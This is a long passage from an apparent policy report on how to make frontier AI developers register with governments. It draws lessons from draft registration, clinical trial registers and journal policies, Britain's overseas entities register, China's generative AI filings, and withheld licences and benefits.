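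Individual states show the same gap. Ohio, which had a licence law, had 580,443 registrants, while Pennsylvania, which has more people, had 436,700. The Massachusetts National Guard's *About Selective Service System* reports that 91.5 per cent of the state's 18-year-old men were ineligible for registration-linked benefits as of 2023, which implies that fewer than one in ten had registered, compared with 39 per cent nationally. Even when the aid penalty was in force, registration rates for men born in 1989 ranged from 44 to 99 per cent across states and territories in 2008, according to the Selective Service System's *Selective Service Status Report*.

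This comparison is imperfect because the list of states without a licence law dates from 2019, some states may have changed their laws since, and the counts don't adjust for young men moving between states. A licence law also doesn't guarantee a high rate. Maryland was not on the list, yet it has about half as many registrants as Missouri, which has a similar population. Even so, the figures are good evidence that an easy way to register matters a great deal. Men in Massachusetts and Ohio risked losing the same federal jobs and training, but far fewer of those in Massachusetts registered.

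Alaska had no licence law, but men there must register to collect the dividend. The dividend fund also shares its records with the agency, which creates an entry for any man it does not already have. Alaska's 36,666 registrants are about 5 per cent of its whole population, roughly the same share as in Ohio and well above Pennsylvania's 3.3 per cent. That high share does not show that a strong penalty can work alone, because the benefit a man could lose is attached to an easy way to register.

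The benefits seem to have worked best when applying for them brought a man to an office or a form that could register him on the spot. A possible federal job in ten years gives an 18-year-old much less reason to look for a separate website. It remains unknown how much the fear of losing benefits added by itself. To measure that, Congress would have had to remove the penalty and keep the registration box on the form, or the reverse.

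### Who bore the cost

One criticism is that the penalties hurt the men who needed the benefits. California estimated that its young men lost more than $99 million in federal and state student aid and job training between 2007 and 2014 because they had not registered. A student whose parents paid for college lost nothing by not registering. Critics also say that poorer men are the least likely to know they must register. The $99 million is not broken down by income, but student aid and job training go largely to people with little money, so the first criticism, at least, is hard to dispute.

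The penalties also continue after a man turns 26, when he can no longer register and the threat of losing benefits cannot make him comply. The government has five years to prosecute him, but the bar on federal employment has no end date.

A man who failed to register can still get the benefit if he shows that he probably did not do so "knowingly and willfully". He can ask the agency for a letter about his case, and the body that controls the benefit then decides. The agency sent 36,593 of these letters in fiscal 2021 and 21,357 in 2025. Officials therefore have to judge what thousands of men knew years earlier, which is much of the work that an automatic loss of benefits is supposed to save.

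Until December 2024, a veteran who had missed draft registration and applied for a federal job needed a ruling from the government's personnel office that he had not deliberately avoided registering. Hinton (2025), in *Changes to Selective Service Registration Requirements*, told agencies to stop sending such cases for a ruling if the applicant could prove he had served on active duty and was now too old to register.

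In 2020 a national commission on military and public service, created by Congress, proposed a simpler remedy. A man refused a federal benefit for not having registered would get 30 days to register, whatever his age. Men would still have a reason to register, but an oversight at 18 would no longer bar them from a career. Congress has not adopted the proposal, and the agency still accepts late registrations only until a man turns 26.

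### Automatic registration

The defence act that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 requires the Selective Service System, from December 2026, to identify, locate and register eligible men itself, using other federal agencies' records. The agency's *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report and FY 2026-2027 Annual Performance Plan* gives the aim as "near-universal coverage". Representative Chrissy Houlahan, who had sponsored the idea in 2024, wanted the agency to spend less on advertising and more on preparing for an emergency.

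The agency sent a proposed rule to the White House on 30 March 2026 and withdrew it on 23 July without explanation. By mid-November it had not submitted a new one and men still had to register themselves, according to El Cronista's *Automatic draft registration is set to start next month*. The law has not changed, and Collins's *Automatic Selective Service System to begin this month* still gave 18 December as the starting date for automatic registration.

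Full operation by then looks very unlikely. Hasbrouck (2026) points out in *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration* that new registration forms alone need public comment periods of 60 and then 30 days. Hasbrouck, who went to prison in 1983 for organising resistance to registration, expects the agency to miss the deadline or ask Congress to postpone or repeal the change, unless it gets new rules in place in time. Neither the House's nor the Senate's version of the next defence bill includes a postponement.

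By asking for automatic registration, the agency conceded that lost benefits, advertising and reminders were not enough. It sent 1.35 million compliance letters in 2024, and the overall registration rate still fell. It also argued that automatic registration would keep men eligible for jobs, training and student aid, the kinds of benefits Congress had threatened to withhold in 1982 to get men to register.

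Automatic registration depends on how complete other agencies' records are. In 1978 the Congressional Budget Office warned that a list made from Social Security and tax records might miss as many as 40 per cent of eligible men. Tax officials feared that some men would evade tax to stay off the list. Federal data have improved since then, but the Selective Service System still lists as a risk that its partners may be unable to supply data in time.

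Some opponents of the draft object to automatic registration on principle. Under the old system a conscientious objector could refuse to register and accept the consequences, but IBTimes UK's *US Military Draft Registration Becomes Automatic in December* notes that automatic registration removes that choice. *Automatic Draft Registration* (2026), from the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby, argues that automation entrenches the draft system and that Congress should repeal the system instead.

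### What carries over to AI developers

Draft registration rates cannot predict how many AI developers would register, because the draft law applies to nearly 19 million young men, many of whom don't know about it, while a law on AI developers would apply to a handful of companies with legal departments. Ignorance and inconvenience probably explain much of the shortfall in draft registration, but neither would keep a large developer unregistered for long. A developer that didn't register would more likely have decided that the law didn't apply to it or that registering wasn't worth the trouble.

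Withholding some benefits would be less effective against wealthy companies. The student-aid penalty put no pressure on students who could pay for college without help, and a developer with plenty of private money could similarly do without a research grant. The fairness problem would be smaller than it was for the draft, but it could grow if a law also covered small laboratories that depended on public grants or computing.

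The timing of registration is a closer parallel. In 2024, 42 per cent of 18-year-olds were on the draft register, compared with 81 per cent of men aged 18 to 25. Many men evidently register years late, when they apply for something or renew a licence. If the only penalty for not registering were losing the right to sell, a developer could likewise wait until it had a product, after the training run that officials most wanted to know about. To get earlier notice, officials would have to withhold something the developer needs before it has a product.

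An AI law could also copy the draft system's registration of people where they apply for the benefit. A public body that checks a developer's registration before signing a contract with it could offer the form at the same time and forward it to the register. This would matter less to a large company than to an 18-year-old, but it would help a developer that had just crossed a threshold, and it would catch accidental lapses. The commission's proposed 30-day period would suit companies too. A late developer could register and regain the benefit, with a fine for the delay if the law provided for one. If the exclusion were permanent, the developer would have no reason to register.

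The loss of the student-aid penalty shows the risk of enforcing registration through another programme. Congress was trying to shorten a long form, and the Massachusetts National Guard describes the fall in draft registration as unintentional. An AI register that relied on a procurement rule or a permit would run the same risk, because the officials in charge of that rule or permit would have their own reasons to simplify it. Legislators can reduce the risk by putting the condition in the registration law itself and making more than one benefit depend on registration.

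Automatic registration would be hard to copy for AI. The federal government already has records of most young men because they have Social Security numbers, pay taxes or apply for visas. It has no comparable records of who is training large AI models, so it would first have to get that information from the companies that supply chips and computing power.

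## Making customers and other third parties refuse the unregistered

American men who fail to register for the draft mostly lose things the government itself provides, such as jobs and training. A law can instead make private parties refuse to deal with the unregistered. The government publishes a list of registered models, requires businesses to check it before they buy or resell a model, and penalises businesses that deal in unlisted models. An unregistered developer then has fewer firms to sell to.

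Customers can check a list only if it is public and gives each model an identifier they can match to what they are buying. They will check it only if they risk a penalty for ignoring it, so officials must sometimes inspect what they bought. An unregistered developer's market shrinks only if nearly everyone refuses to deal with it. If nine out of ten distributors refuse but the tenth can handle all its sales, the developer loses little except some bargaining power.

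### The 2024 proposal

McKernon and colleagues call this mechanism "injunctive action". Most of each entry in their register would stay confidential, but anyone could search a list of registered models, each with its own identifier. Developers would also receive a digital certificate and a logo to display in their products, so customers could check that a model was registered without visiting the register. The duty to check could begin six to twelve months after the register opened, leaving time to tell buyers about it.

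Fines for customers would range from small sums for individuals to a substantial percentage of annual turnover for large organisations. McKernon and colleagues mainly target businesses that build AI into phones, search engines and software, and don't expect the government to pursue ordinary people for chatting with an unregistered model. These businesses would ask their AI suppliers for a contractual guarantee that the model is registered or doesn't need to be, and could normally claim compensation if the guarantee proved false.

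The second line of enforcement is to fine the developer, either a daily sum or a percentage of turnover. A fixed fine is hard to set because an amount that would ruin an academic team would be trivial for a large company. A fine of 1 per cent of turnover would be $100,000 for a firm with $10 million in sales and $200 million for one with $20 billion.

Some of the precedents for these fines are weak. Pfizer's $2.3 billion penalty in 2009 was for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, and Volkswagen's $4.3 billion penalty was for cheating on emissions tests. Legislators can learn little from either case about what fine a court would accept for a missing form. The British register of overseas entities, which McKernon and colleagues also cite, is a closer match. Entities that don't comply face a fixed penalty, a daily penalty until they do, or both.

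A harder problem is that only models above a compute threshold must be registered, so most models will be lawfully absent from the register. A customer who can't find a model there has to work out whether it is illegal or just below the threshold, and the developer holds the compute figures needed to tell. Officials could remove this doubt by also giving an identifier to any smaller model whose developer declares that it is below the threshold. Customers could then refuse every model without an identifier, but the register would be much longer and full of models that don't interest officials.

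### Banks, pharmacies and employers

McKernon and colleagues compare their proposal to three existing checks. Banks must verify their customers' identities and assess the risk that the customers' money is criminal. American pharmacies must confirm that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. Employers must confirm that new staff are allowed to work in the United States, and the government runs an electronic system for this, E-Verify.

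Unlike most AI customers, banks and pharmacies need licences of their own, already undergo inspections, and employ people whose job includes checking. A small firm that subscribes to a writing assistant has none of this. A phone maker or a large software company is more like a bank, since officials can find it easily and its lawyers read its contracts. The analogy therefore supports a duty on large commercial buyers much better than a duty on everyone.

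Employment checks are a less encouraging comparison. The penalties apply to employers who knowingly hire unauthorised workers, so a careless employer can claim to have been deceived. E-Verify, which compares a worker's details with government records, is voluntary for most private employers, because federal law generally requires them only to inspect a worker's documents. Someone who uses another person's identity can also pass the E-Verify check.

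An AI supplier could do the same by showing a customer the registration number of one model and supplying another. A law could penalise any large customer that failed to check a model's registration, whether or not it knew the model was unregistered. It would be harder to stop suppliers from swapping models, because the customer usually sees only the model's answers.

### Medical journals and the 2005 deadline

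The best evidence that refusal by third parties can fill a register comes from medicine. A company or researcher with a disappointing result from a clinical trial may prefer not to publish it. If the trial is on a public register, others at least know that it took place. The US government opened such a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, under a law that covered certain trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions.

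In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that its journals would consider only registered trials for publication. The policy took effect on 13 September 2005. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) compared the register before and after that date.

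| | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All registered studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Trials of treatments, from federal bodies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Trials of treatments, from industry | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Trials of treatments, from universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| Organisations that had registered studies | 667 | 1,969 |

The total rose by 73 per cent in less than five months, mostly in the weeks immediately before and after the deadline. There was no comparison group, and scandals over the drugs Paxil and Vioxx had already increased pressure for openness, but neither scandal explains why the increase was concentrated around the September deadline.

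Much of the growth came from trials that the law did not cover. The law required companies to register trials only when they were testing a product under an application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Registered trials of this kind rose from 2,010 to 3,516, while companies' other registered trials rose from 77 to 1,348. The editors' policy also worked abroad. Over half of the trials that universities, foundations and similar bodies added during the period were outside the United States, compared with about a fifth of their earlier ones. This supports Hadfield's argument that a market check can reach foreign developers, since a researcher abroad may have no reason to fear an American regulator but still want to publish in a leading journal.

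Part of the jump came from a backlog of existing trials, but the register kept growing. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reported that by April 2007 it held more than 40,000 trials and was adding over 200 a week. The editors concluded that registration had gone from the exception to the rule.

That conclusion was premature. The policy had greatly increased the number of registered trials, but that number doesn't show what share of all trials were registered. A 2018 review, *Registration of published randomized trials*, pooled more than 8,000 published trials and found that half of those from recent years had never been registered. Four in five had not been registered before they began.

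The policy also improved what companies wrote, though unevenly. In May 2005, Merck gave no meaningful name for the treatment in 91 per cent of its entries, using phrases like "investigational drug". By October the figure was below 1 per cent, but 21 per cent of GlaxoSmithKline's entries and 11 per cent of Pfizer's were still uninformative. Companies left the main outcome to be measured blank for 24 per cent of the trials they added between May and October. Zarin and colleagues concluded that registration alone was not a good sign that a company was following the policy. Likewise, an AI customer who checks only that a model has a registration number would give its developer no reason to fill in the rest of the form properly.

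### A fine that the FDA has never imposed

American law also relies on fines to get information about clinical trials. Under a 2007 Act, a trial's sponsor (the organisation or person responsible for it) must register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and must normally post a summary of the results within a year of the trial's main completion date. The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, as RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* explains. Inflation adjustments had raised the maximum to $14,724 per study per day by the time *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* appeared. At that rate, a year's delay on one trial would cost about $5.4 million.

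The FDA has never imposed the fine. It first sends a preliminary notice, then reviews the case and may send a formal notice, which gives the sponsor 30 days to fix the problem. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary notices between 2013 and April 2026, but only eight formal ones. The table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page shows no penalty against any of the eight. In October 2026, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

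Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned the FDA for tougher enforcement. According to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024), UAEM's requests included at least 250 preliminary notices a year and fines for sponsors that ignored a formal notice. The FDA agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to impose the fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. An academic project that tracks late results estimates that the FDA could have collected more than $120 billion, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* (The Good Men Project, first published in *Undark*).

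Many sponsors miss the deadline for posting trial results. DeVito and Goldacre's *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007* found 8,863 trials with results due in the register as of January 2021. Sponsors had posted results on time for 39.5 per cent of these trials, and on time or late for 68.8 per cent. The FDA announced in April 2026 that 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to be covered by the requirement still had no results. The methods differ, but both figures suggest that about 30 per cent of results are missing.

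Enforcement is slow partly because it is hard to tell which trials the Act covers. FDA staff have to go through each trial's files to find out, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results*, by TranspariMED, another campaign group. TranspariMED contrasts the agency's figure of 29.6 per cent with an independent tracker's 21.5 per cent. An AI law that left customers or officials to work out which models it covered would give them the same kind of work.

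Reminders are a cheaper tool. In March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers whose results seemed to be missing. UAEM had been contacting 39 sponsors with poor records, and their compliance rose by an average of 2.17 per cent between December and March, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026). There was no comparison group, so UAEM's campaign may not have caused even that small rise.

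### What made the journals' check more effective

The law lets the same agency impose the same fine for failing to register a trial and for failing to post its results. Yet DeVito and Goldacre's audit found that sponsors had registered 88.4 per cent of 27,645 covered trials on time, more than twice the rate for posting results. The editors' policy made registration a condition of publication, but not the posting of results on the register.

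The journals account for only part of the gap. Registering a trial takes much less work than summarising its results, and it doesn't force a company to reveal that its drug failed. DeVito and Goldacre also drew their sample from the register, so the 88.4 per cent leaves out every trial that never registered. Still, together with the rush in 2005, the gap is good evidence that a modest loss people expect to suffer works better than a huge fine they don't expect.

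Officials could make a fine as predictable as a journal's refusal. If the FDA automatically fined every late sponsor, far more results would probably arrive on time. The FDA would struggle to do this because it has thousands of trials to track and the law is unclear, but New York will have only a handful of large developers to watch. If the state imposed its daily penalty whenever a statement was missing, the penalty would have much of the certainty that made the journals effective, though $1,000 a day might still be too little to matter.

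### Trials that the journals let through

The journals' check depends on editors carrying it out, and many don't. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Of these, 146 were registered late (by a median of 193 days), 23 were not registered at all, and seven were in a register that the editors' committee doesn't accept.

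Other journals published 154 of the 176 trials, and *The BMJ* itself published one after accepting the researchers' explanation that a wrong email address had delayed registration. Of these 155 trials, 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the committee's rules, and only 24 of the 155 papers openly admitted the registration problem. *The BMJ*'s editors had already flagged all these trials as suspect, so the figures show how often a refused trial gets published elsewhere but not how common improper registration is.

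Editors have little reason to be strict. According to *Registration of published randomized trials*, some feared losing submissions if they rejected unregistered trials. The editors' committee cannot check whether journals follow its policy, and in April 2025 it stopped keeping a list of those that claimed to, because of doubts about the list's accuracy.

Refusal by one journal still delayed trials. The median trial appeared 12 months after its authors first sent it to *The BMJ*, though any rejected paper would face some delay. A year's delay would hurt an AI developer more, since a rival would probably have released a better model by then. But the developer would face that delay only if most of its large customers refused to deal with it at the same time.

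*The BMJ* also asked authors whether they had registered their trials in advance. Of the 72 who answered about trials registered late, 60 wrongly said that they had. Blanco and colleagues suggest that some misunderstood the question rather than lied, but the answers were useless to editors either way. Blanco's team recommends that editors check the register themselves. AI customers should do the same, even if a contract guarantees that the model is registered. The guarantee may help them recover money later, but it won't prevent them from buying an unregistered model.

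### China's register of generative AI services

China has combined a register of AI services with control over how they reach the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a provider must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. These requirements apply regardless of how much computing went into the model. The measures do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had listed 302 services by the end of 2024.

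App stores are a natural place to enforce such a rule because a few of them control access to most phones. Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store shortly before the measures took effect, telling developers they needed a permit to operate. A foreign developer could therefore lose its Chinese iPhone users without a court ruling against it.

This is better evidence of an app store's power than of a register's. Apple acted before the regulator had published its first list of approved services, so it can't have been checking apps against that list. The list is also closer to a licence than a register, because Chinese officials test a service before listing it and can turn it down. A developer may be missing from the list because officials objected to its model's answers about politics. Legislators who want only the names of developers can adopt the app-store check without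 the testing.

### Models without a customer

Refusal by customers has no effect on a model that a company uses only for its own work. McKernon and colleagues wouldn't require such models to be registered, and even if the requirement covered them, there would be no buyer to enforce it. The cloud company that supplies the computing might be the only outside firm able to refuse.

Some developers publish a model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Removing the model from the register doesn't delete the copies that thousands of people may already have. A developer that gives its model away may also lose little if businesses stop using it, particularly if its aim is prestige or research.

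The burden then falls on the users. A hospital might build a system on a downloaded model and discover two years later that the developer never registered it or let the registration lapse. The hospital couldn't easily register the model itself, because the form that McKernon and colleagues propose requires information about training data, computing and security that only the developer has. It would have to replace the model or break the law.

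Legislators could reduce this harm by requiring a registration check when a model is first distributed. Websites that host models for download could require a registration number before publishing any model above the threshold. A developer could still use its own website or file-sharing networks, but an unregistered model would not appear where most businesses look. The law could give businesses that already use an unregistered model a fixed period to replace it. If the developer has disappeared, the law could let any business that still distributes the model file a simplified registration.

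### Customers who cannot identify the model

Many businesses never deal with the developer of the model they use. A law firm may buy a research tool from a software company that gets its answers through a reseller, and the reseller may switch between several models depending on price. The law firm can check the software company's name but may not know which model produced a particular answer. Penalising the firm for using an unregistered model would be unfair and wouldn't help officials much.

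McKernon and colleagues propose certificates that would solve only part of this problem. They compare these to the digital certificates behind the padlock symbol in a web browser. The browser checks those automatically on every secure connection to confirm which website the user has reached. A model's certificate could similarly confirm that an answer came from a registered developer's computers. It wouldn't prove which model had run on them, so a developer could register one model and quietly serve another.

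A workable duty would apply to the company that buys directly from the developer, since it has the contract and can demand technical details. That company would pass the registration number on to its own customers and notify them whenever it changed models. Businesses further down the chain would have to keep the number but not verify it. If officials found an unregistered model in use, they could follow the numbers back to the first company that should have refused it. To catch a developer that switched models, officials would still need an informant or access to the developer's internal records.

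### Choosing who has to check

About a dozen leading journals could influence thousands of researchers, whereas millions of customers buy from a few AI developers. If a law required every customer to check a developer's registration, officials would have to supervise far more companies than if they pursued the developers directly. The claim that a market check needs no large enforcement body would then be wrong.

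The advantage returns if the duty covers only a few large distributors, such as app stores, cloud marketplaces, phone makers and the biggest software companies. Officials could inspect all of them every year by comparing the models they sell with the register. These companies also have enough at stake to take a fine seriously, and they have the legal staff to comply. Smaller customers could rely on their supplier's registration number.

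A distributor, such as a cloud company, would be reluctant to remove a popular unregistered model if it earned a large commission on the model or had invested in its developer. Because there are so few leading developers, refusing one could also leave the distributor with a worse product than its competitors. The editors had a similar fear of losing submissions, but distributors would have more money at stake. The law would have to make all the large distributors start refusing unregistered models on the same day, so that none lost business by obeying first.

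Customers could use New York's published list of developers to check whether a supplier may lawfully operate. The list names companies rather than models, which is enough for this purpose. To enforce registration through the market, the legislature would need to require the largest distributors to consult the list, penalize those that don't, and give developers a short period to correct a lapse before distributors cut them off.

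## Withholding government benefits, licences and legal rights

A government can directly refuse its own benefits to an unregistered developer, whereas app stores and cloud companies will turn one away only if a law makes them. The government can require registration for public contracts, building approvals, tax breaks, export licences or the right to bring claims in court. Different offices control these benefits, and while some could check a register in seconds, others would have to exercise judgement.

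| Benefit | Who grants it | How the check works | Developers that want it most | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public contracts | Each purchasing body | Automatic, before the award | Those that sell to government | Agencies that wanted the model |
| Data centre permits | Local and state planning bodies | Once, before construction | Those that build their own sites | Landlords, builders and towns |
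| Data centre tax relief | State tax and development offices | At each claim | Owners and tenants of large sites | Few people, since the state keeps the money |
| Export licences | US Commerce Department | Case by case, with wide discretion | Those with foreign customers or staff | The foreign customers and staff |
| Research funds, public computing | Funding agencies | Automatic, on application | Universities and small laboratories | Students and research partners |
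| Protection from lawsuits | Legislatures, with courts applying it | When someone sues | Those whose customers do risky work | Nobody; injured people can claim more easily |
| Relief from state rules | Congress or the state | Automatic, if the law names the register | Those working in many states | Customers, if compliance costs reach them |
| Right to sue | Legislatures, with courts applying it | When the other side objects | Those with debts or contracts to enforce | The company's own creditors |

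### What AI laws and proposals would withhold

Public contracts are the easiest benefit to tie to a register, because the US government already does it. For most federal contracts, a company must be registered in the System for Award Management, the federal register of contractors, both when it bids and when it wins the award, and it must renew its registration every year. Until the government relaxed the rule in November 2024, a bidder could lose a contract if its registration lapsed briefly between the bid and the award. Contracting officers could also check a register of AI developers with little extra work.

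The government has also set conditions on the AI it buys. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An official has to interpret those principles, but could check whether a developer or training run is registered by looking it up.

Withholding data centre permits would put pressure on a developer before it has a product. But many developers rent computing in buildings that other companies own, so a planning office that checked only the applicant would check the landlord rather than the developer. The office also has nothing left to withhold once the building is finished. Tax relief would give a state leverage for longer, because operators replace their chips every few years and the state could ask for proof of registration each time. Virginia, for example, exempts data centre equipment from sales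 tax, normally on the condition that the site brings at least $150 million of investment and 50 jobs, and tenants can benefit too.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests reserving the newest chips for regulated developers. This would also hurt an unregistered developer before training, and few companies could ignore it while chips are scarce. The proposal assumes that frontier training will keep needing huge concentrations of chips, and it would be much less effective if better algorithms or training across many sites changed that. Developers would also keep the chips they already own. An American company that buys chips for domestic use needs no export licence, so Congress would probably have to create a new power to restrict these purchases.

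Withholding research grants and free public computing would be a poor penalty, because few of the universities and small laboratories that depend on them train anything near 10^26 FLOP. The threat would mainly affect groups with no duty to register.

Several bills have offered protection from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield a developer from some civil claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer used its model, if the developer published specified technical documents and kept them up to date. California's SB 813, from the same year, proposed a defence in injury cases for developers whose models a state-approved private body had certified. Granting this protection harms bystanders in a way that withholding it does not, because an injured patient may lose a claim. The protection therefore makes more sense in return for something demanding,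 such as independent safety testing, than for registration, which produces only a list of names and addresses.

Relief from state AI laws would appeal to developers that dislike complying with several laws at once. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June on a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. Such an override normally applies to every developer, so to reward registration Congress would have to limit it to registered developers and leave state law in force for the rest. California's SB 53 has a similar arrangement on a small scale. The state can designate a federal incident-reporting rule, and a developer that declares it will follow that rule is then treated as meeting the state's reporting requirement.

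### British land owned from abroad

The best working model of a register enforced by withholding a public benefit is Britain's Register of Overseas Entities. People had long used foreign companies to own London houses anonymously. Parliament created the register through the Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022, which it passed quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine. An overseas company that owns British land must name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. In England and Wales, this duty applies retroactively to land bought since January 1999.

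HM Land Registry, which records who owns land in England and Wales, will not record an overseas company as the new owner of a property unless the company is on the Register of Overseas Entities. For land that overseas companies already owned, it added a restriction to each title, which generally stops an unregistered owner from selling the land, mortgaging it or granting a long lease. A buyer's solicitor sees the restriction in an ordinary search and advises the client not to buy. The company must also confirm or correct its entry every year. If it fails to, the Land Registry treats it as unregistered, so the same penalty encourages companies both to register and to keep their entries up to date.

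Officials expected about 32,000 companies to register. Roughly three-fifths had done so by the deadline of 31 January 2023, and the total reached about 30,000 over the following year or so. The Act also has direct sanctions, including fines of up to £2,500 a day, so compliance can't be attributed to the restriction on titles alone. But a fine is hard to collect from a company whose directors and bank accounts are abroad, while the restriction applies to land, which the company can't move abroad.

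Getting companies onto the register proved easier than finding out who owned the properties. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) compared the register with land records and found that essential information about the owners of about 70 per cent of the properties was still missing or closed to the public. Most of the gaps came from choices in the law, such as keeping details of trusts confidential, rather than from companies breaking it. A developer could likewise register an AI subsidiary correctly without telling officials who controls the model, if the form didn't require that information.

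The restriction also has little effect on an owner who does not plan to sell. If a family intends to keep a house for thirty years, only the fines put pressure on it in the meantime. The Act protects some outsiders, for example by letting a lender with an existing mortgage sell the property if the owner defaults. An AI law would need similar exceptions for a developer's creditors and customers.

### Courts closed to unregistered companies

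An American company that does business outside its home state usually has to register in the other state as a "foreign" corporation. In most states, a company that hasn't registered can't pursue a case in the state's courts, but this is cheap to fix. If the other side objects, the judge typically pauses the case until the company files its form and pays any overdue fees and penalties. New York charges a corporation $225 for the application. An unregistered company's contracts generally remain valid, and it can still defend itself if sued.

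A company that expects to bring few lawsuits can therefore wait to register until it needs to sue. Alabama long refused to enforce contracts that a company had made before registering, even if it registered later. This harsher rule was harder to ignore, but it gave a windfall to customers who had not paid their bills.

The bar would be weaker still against AI developers. States can't close the federal courts to claims under federal law, which include copyright and patent cases and many trade secret disputes. A developer would care most about these claims if a rival copied its model.

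US copyright law has a better way to discourage delay. The owner of an American work generally has to apply for registration before suing over a copy, but can apply after the copying has happened. However, the owner can usually recover fixed damages of up to $150,000 per work, and legal fees after winning, only if the copying began after registration. An AI law could similarly give a developer that registers late its tax relief or legal protection only from the day it filed.

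### Licences suspended for unrelated failures

Governments have also withheld licences to enforce obligations unrelated to the licence. Since 1996, federal law has required US states to have procedures for suspending the driver's, professional and recreational licences of parents who owe child support. Maine, which began earlier, reported collecting tens of millions of dollars from parents it had warned while revoking very few licences. Some of those parents would have paid anyway, but the threat probably worked on people who had the money and didn't want to pay, such as self-employed parents, who had no employer to deduct support from their wages.

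The results look much worse for people who can't pay. Crozier and Garrett (2020), in *Driven to Failure*, counted more than 1.2 million people in North Carolina, about one in seven of driving age, with active licence suspensions for not paying traffic fines or not appearing in court. The figure leaves out drivers who paid promptly to avoid suspension, so it can't measure the total effect. But such a large backlog suggests that suspension does not reliably bring people back into compliance.

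A suspension can also make the original failure harder to put right, because a person who needs to drive to work cannot easily pay a fine after losing their licence. In a 2007 survey of New Jersey drivers by Carnegie and colleagues at Rutgers University, 42 per cent of those who had lost their licence said they had lost a job as a result. Of those, 45 per cent couldn't find another, and most who did earned less. The survey covered suspensions for all reasons and relied on drivers' own accounts.

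Like the parent who can pay, a large AI developer could still comply after being penalised, because it would only have to complete a registration form. It would rarely fall into the same trap as North Carolina's drivers. The businesses around it are more exposed. If a state refused an electricity connection to a half-built data centre because one tenant had not registered, the landlord and the other tenants would bear most of the cost.

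### How closely the benefit should relate to the duty

Judging by these cases, a government should withhold a benefit only if the office that grants it has its own reason to want the information on the register. HM Land Registry has an interest in knowing who owns land, and an agency that buys an AI model needs to know who made it and whom to call when it fails. An office that issues driver's licences has no comparable interest in an unpaid court fee, and a college has none in a student's draft registration.

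Officials who use the register in their own work notice its errors and have a reason to keep checking registration, unlike the lawmakers who dropped draft registration as a condition of student aid. A close connection between the benefit and the activity that must be registered also limits the harm, because the penalty affects that activity and not the rest of a company's business.

If legislators withhold only benefits closely related to the duty to register, the closest one may be something a developer can do without, such as the right to bid for public contracts when the company never sells to government. It is then better to add other closely related benefits than to withhold something more painful but less relevant, as legislators will be tempted to do. Public contracts, relief from duplicate AI reporting and benefits tied to large computing sites are all related closely enough. Most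 research grants are not, and neither is the general right to sue, although the right to sue over the unregistered model itself is.

### The voluntary federal framework of June 2026

The US federal government has tried an approach with no written penalty. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to show officials their most capable models before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and another draft would have given officials 90 days for it.

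The order applies to models with advanced cybersecurity abilities, whatever their training compute. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which of them are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model in development will count. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

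In return, the developer gets an early answer about its model's status, protection for its confidential information and intellectual property, and a say in who receives the model first. The order offers no money, no immunity from lawsuits and no assurance that officials won't interfere with the release. It does tell officials to look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. The president could have used both benefits as incentives by reserving them for developers that take part, but the order doesn't do this.

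The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, but another clause preserves every power that agencies already have. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, reads the statement as a bar on such requirements, which goes further than the wording. A further clause denies companies any enforceable right under the order, so a developer that joined couldn't sue to make the government keep its side of the arrangement.

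Officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but that the thresholds and tests were classified and the White House would not release the rest. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

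### Export controls on Claude Fable 5

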